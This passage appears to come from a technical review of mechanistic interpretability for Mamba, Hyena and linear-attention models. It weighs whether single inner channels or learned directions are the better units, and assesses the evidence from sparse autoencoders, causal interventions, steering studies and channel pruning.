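These comparisons don't test individual channels. An atom that used one key channel and one value channel would change a single entry of the memory, and an atom that used one key channel and all the value channels would change a whole row. Testing such atoms would show how much learned directions improve on the existing channels.

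### MambaCoders trace a feature back to one channel

*Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* (2026) takes a different approach, adapting transcoders to Mamba. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of part of a model instead of reconstructing its own input. In transformers, researchers usually train one to imitate an MLP. Mamba has no separate MLP, so a MambaCoder reads the residual stream before a Mamba block and predicts what the whole block will add to it.

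The demonstration uses a four-layer Mamba model trained on simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model's top prediction is "excited". If the preceding text mentions eating toast for breakfast, the top prediction becomes "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 becomes strongly active. Artificially activating this feature after "I'm so" also makes "hungry" the top prediction, and activating it while the model writes stories produces stories about food.

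The method then traces feature 3498 to its source, treating each inner channel as a separate attention head because each has its own weights on earlier tokens. According to the trace, the main contribution to the feature came from the word "eat" through channel 920 in layer 0. Of the inner channels in these studies, channel 920 comes closest to being readable.

The published formula multiplies the output of inner channel $h$ by entry $h$ of a vector in the residual stream, but the two use different coordinates. The correct calculation first maps the feature's direction back through the block's output matrix. Unless the code does this, channel 920 may not be the channel that carried the information.

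The trace also treats the short convolution and gate as simple rescaling, which the write-up calls a rough approximation. Even if the trace is right, one prompt doesn't establish the channel's meaning, because the channel might carry many other words in other texts. The experiment also activated the feature without removing the channel.

### Genome models built on Hyena

The evidence for Hyena comes from DNA, which has an advantage over ordinary text. Biologists have already labelled many parts of genomes, so researchers can compare a feature with those labels instead of asking a language model to describe it.

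Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes SAEs trained on layer 26 of Evo 2, a large genome model built on StripedHyena 2. Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the Arc Institute, which developed the model, found features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding segments of genes, for short DNA patterns where proteins bind, and for aspects of protein structure.

*Contrastive feature search* describes the labelling method as starting from a concept biologists already recognize, then looking for features that respond to it. This is an efficient way to find useful features, but it doesn't measure how many features in the dictionary are readable. A large dictionary is also more likely to contain a match by chance than a smaller set of channels.

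*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) applied a similar approach to the third layer of HyenaDNA, a much smaller model. It scored each feature by both how many of its active positions fell within known protein-binding sites on human chromosome 14 and how many of those sites the feature covered.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest to comparing channels with features. In Evo 2, SAE features were more interpretable than the model's raw embeddings in 42 of 55 tests of genomic concepts. How far this result applies to single channels depends on how the embeddings were scored, because a method that combines all the coordinates of an embedding can find information that can't be read from any single channel.

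### Most dictionaries are on the wrong vector for this question

| Study | What the dictionary describes |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The residual stream after every block |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | The residual stream at the middle layer |
| Young | The memory of one head |
| *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* | What a block adds to the residual stream, predicted from its input |
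| Goodfire | The activations of layer 26 in Evo 2 |

None of these dictionaries describes the widened vector that Mamba-1's scan runs on. Because the output matrix mixes the inner channels, a readable feature in the residual stream may come from hundreds of them or mostly from one. Conversely, an inner channel could be readable even if every residual channel were polysemantic.

Readable channels are also more plausible in the inner vector than in Mamba's residual stream, because the inner vector's axes pass the algebraic test and the residual stream's axes don't.

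### Dictionaries have faults of their own

Learned features depend on how the dictionary was trained. Young found that fewer than 1 percent of WriteSAE atoms had a close counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.9) in a dictionary trained from a different random seed. The number of atoms of each general type was much more stable. An atom therefore belongs to one of many possible ways to divide up the memory, and naming it doesn't make it a natural part of the model.

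The residual-stream dictionaries in *Towards Universality* look more stable, with an average correlation of 0.806 between two sets trained on the same model, but correlation measures whether two features respond to the same text, while cosine similarity measures whether they point in the same direction. Cosine similarity is also a strict test for atoms, because the similarity of two atoms is the similarity of their key parts multiplied by the similarity of their value parts. If each part matches at 0.94, the atoms match at only 0.88.

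A dictionary can also pick up structure from the data rather than from what the model has learned. Roy and colleagues tried to identify market conditions from SAE features. Features from the trained model had an F1 score of 0.398 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.364 for features from a Mamba with random weights and 0.435 for a simple classifier on the raw inputs. Individual features still had readable associations, including one feature's correlation of 0.79 with an index of financial stress, but these may only reflect volatility in the model's inputs.

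Channels avoid some of these problems because they need no extra training, are the same in every study of the model, and together represent the activation without reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that researchers don't know how much SAEs improve on a transformer's neurons, because recent work on circuits has left neurons out of the comparison. It recommends trying the neurons first.

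That advice applies even more to Mamba's inner channels, which have been studied less. But flaws in dictionaries aren't evidence that channels are readable. Two dictionaries can divide the same information differently even when every channel is a mixture, like the first channel in the two-channel example, which had the same value for two different features.

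## Does the computation depend on single channels or on directions that combine them?

A channel with no readable meaning could still be essential to the model's output, so its causal role has to be tested separately. Most causal experiments on Mamba have changed whole layers, token positions or directions that combine many channels. The few that changed single channels don't show that a channel was the right unit. The most precise results concern the state entries inside a channel, and which entries matter depends on the text.

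### Four ways to change a channel

Suppose a channel averages 10 over many texts, equals 12 on the current text and equals 8 on another.

| Intervention | New value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 0 | Removes the constant 10 as well as the 2 that is specific to this text |
| Replace it with its average | 10 | Removes only what is specific to this text |
| Swap in its value from another text | 8 | Replaces this text's information with the other text's |
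| Scale it, for example by 2 | 24 | Enlarges the constant and the variation together |

The effect of removing a channel can depend on the value that replaces it. As described earlier, zeroing the largest residual channel of an attention model did enormous damage, while replacing it with its average value did little.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, note that replacing activations with zeros or averages can produce activations that never occur in normal use. Swapping in an activation from another text uses a value that did occur. But if we swap only one channel, the resulting vector combines values from two texts, and that combination may never occur in normal use either.

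### An important channel can carry parts of two features

Suppose a model stores two features in a two-channel vector, with feature A along (0.6, 0.8) and feature B along (0.8, −0.6). Later layers read each feature with a dot product. When both features equal 5, the vector is (7, 1).

| Intervention | Vector | Reading of A | Reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Zero the first channel | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
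| Zero the second channel | (7, 0) | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Remove A's direction | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |

The first channel looks essential and the second looks almost irrelevant, although both features use both channels. If B were −5, the vector would be (−1, 7), and the second channel would look essential. Removing a feature's direction, rather than a channel, changes that feature without affecting the other. So a large effect from removing one channel shows that the model uses what the channel carries, but a direction that combines several channels may describe the computation better.

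Swapping activations along a direction can also mislead us about what the model uses. Suppose the first channel is 1 for one name and −1 for another, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second channel, which is always 0. If we replace the component along the diagonal between the two channels with its value for the other name, (1, 0) becomes (0, −1) and the output changes. The swap has moved information from an unused channel into a used one, which the model doesn't normally do. According to the abstract of a paper listed by MATS, a research training programme, swapping subspaces (sets of directions) can work, but we need further evidence before we can say that the model uses the subspace.

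### Circuit studies work with layers, positions and directions

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied how a 48-layer Mamba model with 370 million parameters completes sentences about three friends, two of whom give something to the third. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the prompt ends with "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The correct answer is "Lucas", and the model correctly completes about 96 percent of such sentences.

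They changed one name in the prompt and swapped the resulting activations into the original run, one layer and one token position at a time. Layers 0 and 39 mattered most. They then searched for small sets of layers that could do the task when only those layers passed prompt-specific information between tokens. Every set included layers 39 and 15, but only 18 percent included layer 0.

In layer 39, they swapped the inputs to the short convolution one weight position at a time, for all channels together. The names entered the scan mostly through the weight for the preceding token, so each name arrived one token late. In this model the weights for the token three places back are all zero, probably because of a bug in the training code, so the convolution reaches back only two tokens. Wang and colleagues saw the same one-token delay when Mamba copied repeated text.

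Another experiment used directions. For each name, it averaged 50 to 100 vectors from the input to layer 39's scan. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's made the model favour the new name more than 95 percent of the time. The averages transferred among the first three name positions in the prompt, but much less well between those and the last two, where a name occurs for the second time.

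This is good evidence that a direction in the inner vector carries the name. The experiment always changed the whole vector, so we can't tell whether the direction involves all 2,048 inner channels or only a few. Transferring only the ten channels in which two names differ most would help settle this.

They also found that they could remove about half the layers with little loss of accuracy, and mention a privileged basis shared by all layers as one possible explanation. But removing the same layers would have the same effect if we rotated the residual stream and adjusted every layer to match, so the result suggests that layers share an encoding but can't show that the encoding is aligned with the channel axes.

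Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for the places where a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model recalls facts. They ran it on a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", and again with Pelé as the subject. In the second run, they restored one activation from the first and measured how far the probability of "basketball" recovered:

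$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}}-p_{\text{Pelé}}}.$$

If the probability is 0.8 for Jordan, 0.1 for Pelé and 0.45 after the restoration, the effect is 0.5. Over 400 facts, restoring the residual stream had large effects in two places: the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, and the prompt's last token in the later layers. Restoring the scan's output over ten layers at a time had a large effect only at the prompt's last token. All these experiments restored complete vectors, so they measure the effect of a whole layer or group of layers at one token position.

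A second set of experiments inserted false facts by changing a weight matrix $W$ to

$$W + a\,b^{\top}.$$

The vector $b$ determines which inputs trigger the change, and the matrix then adds $a$ to its output. The edit would involve a single input channel only if $b$ lay along an axis, which the method doesn't require. On 2,000 examples, edits worked best in the block's output matrix, but edits to either of its two input matrices also scored well over a range of early and middle layers. Successfully inserting a fact somewhere is therefore weak evidence that the model normally stores it there.

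Sharma and colleagues also replaced the input to the convolution and scan with its average at chosen tokens, which stops information about those tokens from reaching later ones. Doing this to the subject's tokens around layers 43 to 48 sharply lowered the probability of the right answer. Endy and colleagues blocked smaller groups of channels in their knockout experiments, but the smallest group was still a third of the channels in each layer.

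### The "subspace bottlenecks" appear to be single coordinates

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (ICML 2026), Mohan, Gupta and colleagues report that multiplying selected activations by a constant improves Mamba. The conference abstract gives an average gain of 8.27 percent across five models and six benchmarks. The latest version of the paper gives the same average for seven models.

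They found the activations in four steps, using a 24-layer model with 130 million parameters:

1. They split the model's weights into simpler components and calculated an entropy for each layer, which measures how evenly importance is spread over them. Layer 20 had the highest entropy, and they identified it as the bottleneck.
2. For each text, they averaged the layer's activation vectors over tokens, giving more weight to tokens with more influence in Mamba's hidden attention matrices.
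3. They kept the coordinates of this average that varied most across texts and called them "Delta-sensitive subspaces", after the step size Δ. There were 668 of them.
4. They zeroed each one separately and measured next-token accuracy. They then multiplied 435 whose removal lowered accuracy by more than 2 percent by 5, and 155 whose removal made little difference by 2.

These subspaces are numbered from 0 to 767, so each one appears to be a single channel despite the name. The model has 768 residual channels and 1,536 inner channels, so the numbering fits the vector that the block adds to the residual stream better than the vector on which the scan runs. The paper, however, describes the activations as the scan's hidden state. If they are instead what the block adds to the residual stream, the output matrix has already mixed the inner channels, and these coordinates have no decay or step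 size of their own.

The paper also describes the bottleneck as a small number of dominant subspaces, but the intervention changes 590 of 768 coordinates (77 percent). The diagnosis of layer 20 is also confusing, because Mohan and colleagues equate low entropy with a bottleneck in their slides but chose layer 20 for its high entropy.

The controls barely support the claimed gain. The table below shows next-token accuracy on text from IFEval, a benchmark that normally tests whether complete answers follow instructions. Without steering, accuracy was 72.5 percent.

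| What they amplified | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Selected coordinates in layer 20 | 72.5 |
| Selected coordinates in layer 19 | 69.0 |
| Selected coordinates in layer 21 | 59.0 |
| Random coordinates in layer 20 | 67.0 |
| Highest-variance coordinates in layer 20 | 33.5 |
| All coordinates in layer 20 | 61.5 |

The chosen target did the least harm, but it didn't outperform the unmodified model. Elsewhere the paper reports a 17.5 percent gain on IFEval as Mamba's largest on any benchmark, yet it gives Mamba's average gain as 23.32 percent. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the two figures must use different units or one is wrong.

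The gain was also small on the data used to choose the multiplier. A multiplier of 5, the best of the 17 tried, raised accuracy from 47.0 to 48.5 percent. A multiplier of 1.5 lowered it to 43.0 percent and a multiplier of 2 gave 47.4 percent, which suggests that differences of about a point could be noise.

The zeroing experiments are more informative about channels. Zeroing any one of the 435 coordinates lowered accuracy by more than 2 percent, so if their effects added up, the total would exceed 870 percent. Yet zeroing all the Delta-sensitive coordinates together raised accuracy from 63.5 to 78.0 percent, while zeroing a random group lowered it to 50.0 percent. If these figures are right, the coordinates depend on one another so strongly that testing them one at a time can't show what the group does.

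Mohan and colleagues also trained a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, that scored higher on long-context tests. Its results don't isolate the bottleneck because it combines several parallel scans, sparse attention, new gates and other changes. A more direct test would be to amplify 590 random perpendicular directions at layer 20 with the same multipliers. If that worked equally well, the channel axes would have no special role in the intervention.

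### Splitting a channel into its state entries

Each inner channel of Mamba-1 has 16 state entries. Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, measures how much each one contributes to the channel's output. In the notation used earlier for Mamba, with $g_t[c]$ for the gate, entry $n$ contributes

$$m_t[c,n] = g_t[c]\,C_t[n]\,h_t[c,n],$$

and the gated output is exactly the sum of these contributions plus the direct path through $D$. If we leave out a set $P$ of entries, the output at each token changes by the sum of their contributions. Squaring this and adding over the tokens gives the total error:

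$$\sum_t\Big(\sum_{n\in P} m_t[c,n]\Big)^2 = \sum_{n\in P}\sum_{n'\in P} G[n,n'], \qquad G[n,n'] = \sum_t m_t[c,n]\,m_t[c,n'].$$

After one pass over a text, the table $G$ gives the error from removing any set of entries without running the model again. Suppose one entry contributes 2 at the first token and 1 at the second, and another contributes −1 at both. Then $G$ has 5 and 2 on its diagonal and −3 off it. Removing the first entry gives an error of 5, but removing both gives an error of only 5 + 2 − 3 − 3 = 1, because their contributions mostly cancel. An entry's importance therefore depends on what else we remove, even when we measure the error exactly.

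A channel reads its memory as a weighted sum of 16 state entries. This alone doesn't make the entries natural units, because we could rotate them and still split the output exactly. The original entries differ from rotated ones in that each decays without mixing with the others, so we can delete one without affecting what the rest store. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) explains that Mamba-3's memory can rotate as well as decay. Rotation moves contents between the two entries of a pair, so the smallest separate memory is the pair.

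### The important entries change with the text

Bhattacharya kept half the entries in each channel, using either a fixed set chosen from other texts or a new set chosen for each stretch of 1,024 tokens. In the most affected layer of each model, choosing a new set for each stretch roughly halved the error compared with the fixed set. This held for Mamba-1 models from 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, for Falcon Mamba and for Mamba-2.

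To find the cause, Bhattacharya held one control at a time at its average value. The table shows the error with newly chosen entries divided by the error with fixed entries, so a value near 1 means that choosing the entries again hardly helps.

| What varies with the token | Mamba-1, 130 million | Mamba-2, 780 million |
|---|---|---|
| $B$, $C$ and the step size | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| All except $B$ | 0.96 | 0.97 |
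| All except $C$ | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| All except the step size | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Most of the change comes from $B$, which sets how strongly a token writes to each entry. The step size has little influence because all the entries in a Mamba-1 channel share it, so it can favour one entry over another only through their different decay rates. The ratio of 0.96 is also a control for choosing entries after seeing the text, which brings almost no advantage unless $B$ varies.

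All the channels in a Mamba-1 layer share $B$, so a token that writes strongly to entry 5 does so in every channel, in proportion to that channel's input and step size. The slow entries moved in and out of the important half most often, probably because they accumulate what was written over a long stretch of text.

The kind of text made a modest difference. The set of important entries changed 1.15 to 1.32 times as much between prose, code and technical writing as within one of them. In a pilot, the factor was 1.28, below the 1.5 Bhattacharya had set as a target beforehand.

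The next table shows perplexity for the whole model when it uses half its state entries.

| Model | All entries | Fixed half | Half chosen from the text being scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1, 130 million | 12.38 | 14.16 | 11.84 |
| Mamba-1, 2.8 billion | 6.82 | 7.43 | 6.66 |
| Falcon Mamba, 7 billion | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.44 |
| Mamba-2, 780 million | 8.07 | 8.53 | 7.33 |

The scores in the last column are better than the complete model's only because the choice of entries uses the tokens that the model has to predict. When Bhattacharya chose the entries using the first half of each stretch of text and scored the second half, the smallest model had a perplexity of 11.69, compared with 12.19 for a fixed set and 10.37 for the complete model. Choosing from earlier text closed only about a quarter of the gap between the fixed set and the complete model, because the important entries change within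 a few hundred tokens.

Keeping a random half of the entries raised the smallest model's perplexity to 127, so the entries are far from interchangeable. But a fixed label such as "entry 3 of channel 300 is unimportant" could hold for one paragraph but not the next.

### Removing half the key channels

Nazari and Rusch removed key channels permanently, to make the memory of trained linear-attention models smaller. They had a reason to expect this to work. A memory matrix may have room for many independent directions but use few of them, which they measure with the effective rank

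$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's singular values, its strengths along perpendicular directions, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. With strengths of 10, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 1.03 out of a possible 4. Trained models tend to have a low effective rank.

Rotating the keys leaves the effective rank unchanged, so a low value means that the memory relies on few directions, whichever way they point. Keeping only the best directions would require a rotation that the short convolution rules out, as explained earlier. Deleting whole channels avoids this problem because each remaining channel keeps its own filter. The method deletes the same channels from the queries and the keys, together with their weights and filters, and existing GPU code can run the smaller model.

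They compared five ways of choosing which channels to keep in a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters. The "gradient" method keeps the channels whose weights most affect the prediction error. The "rank-based" method keeps channels whose activations are as close to linearly independent as possible. The table shows results after brief further training.

| How they chose the channels | WikiText perplexity, half removed | LAMBADA perplexity, half removed | Average accuracy, half removed (%) | Average accuracy, three quarters removed (%) |
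|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.9 | 11.5 | 57.8 | 54.6 |
| Size of weights | 16.8 | 13.0 | 57.2 | 55.3 |
| Size of weights and inputs | 16.6 | 11.7 | 57.8 | 55.4 |
| Gradient | 16.4 | 10.5 | 58.3 | 56.8 |
| Rank-based | 16.3 | 12.0 | 58.0 | 56.2 |
| Original model | 16.8 | 9.7 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

Several pruned models beat the original on WikiText, which suggests that the further training helped by itself. A fairer baseline would be the original model with the same further training. On the other two measures, every pruned model did worse than the original, though only slightly when half the channels were removed.

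Random selection came within half a point of the best method's accuracy at 50 percent removal, and it beat the rank-based method on LAMBADA. The choice of method mattered more without further training. Removing half the corresponding channels from a 7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model raised perplexity from 14.5 to between 16.7 and 17.6 with the gradient and rank-based methods, and to 25.7 with a method based on the size of the weights.

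The gradient method also depended on the sample text. In a DeltaNet model with three quarters of its key channels removed, perplexity ranged from 44.9 to 53.8 across samples with the gradient method, but only from 41.5 to 41.7 with the rank-based method. A channel's importance score can therefore depend on the text used to measure it.

Average scores do not show the loss of memory that removing channels can cause. After the rank-based method removed half the key channels from the Gated DeltaNet model, its accuracy fell from 81.3 to 61.9 percent on a task that requires finding a fact in 4,000 tokens of text. Qwen3.5, which also has attention layers, stayed at 100 percent, perhaps because attention could still retrieve the fact.

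### Does redundancy count against single channels?

A short round of training restores nearly all the accuracy after a random half of the key channels is removed. This is evidence against the idea that each key channel does something no other channel can, because training would then be unlikely to make up for the loss so quickly. But the training also gives the remaining channels a chance to take over, so the result is better evidence of what the model can learn to do without than of what it was using before.

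A redundant channel can still be privileged in the other senses. Two channels could carry the same readable information, so that either one could be removed even though both are meaningful. The algebraic test doesn't depend on a channel's importance, and Nazari and Rusch could delete channels cleanly only because the convolution treats each one separately.

One could test whether directions are better units than channels by rotating the keys and queries after the convolution, while the model runs, and keeping the best half of the directions. This would be slower than deleting channels, but it would show how much is lost by selecting single channels instead of directions. Young's experiments partly address this question, since each learned atom combines many key channels and many value channels, but they don't compare these atoms with atoms confined to single channels.

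None of the models that Nazari and Rusch pruned has a separate decay for each key channel. Kimi Linear does, and its key channels may be less replaceable because removing those that decay slowly would also remove the model's longest-lasting memory.
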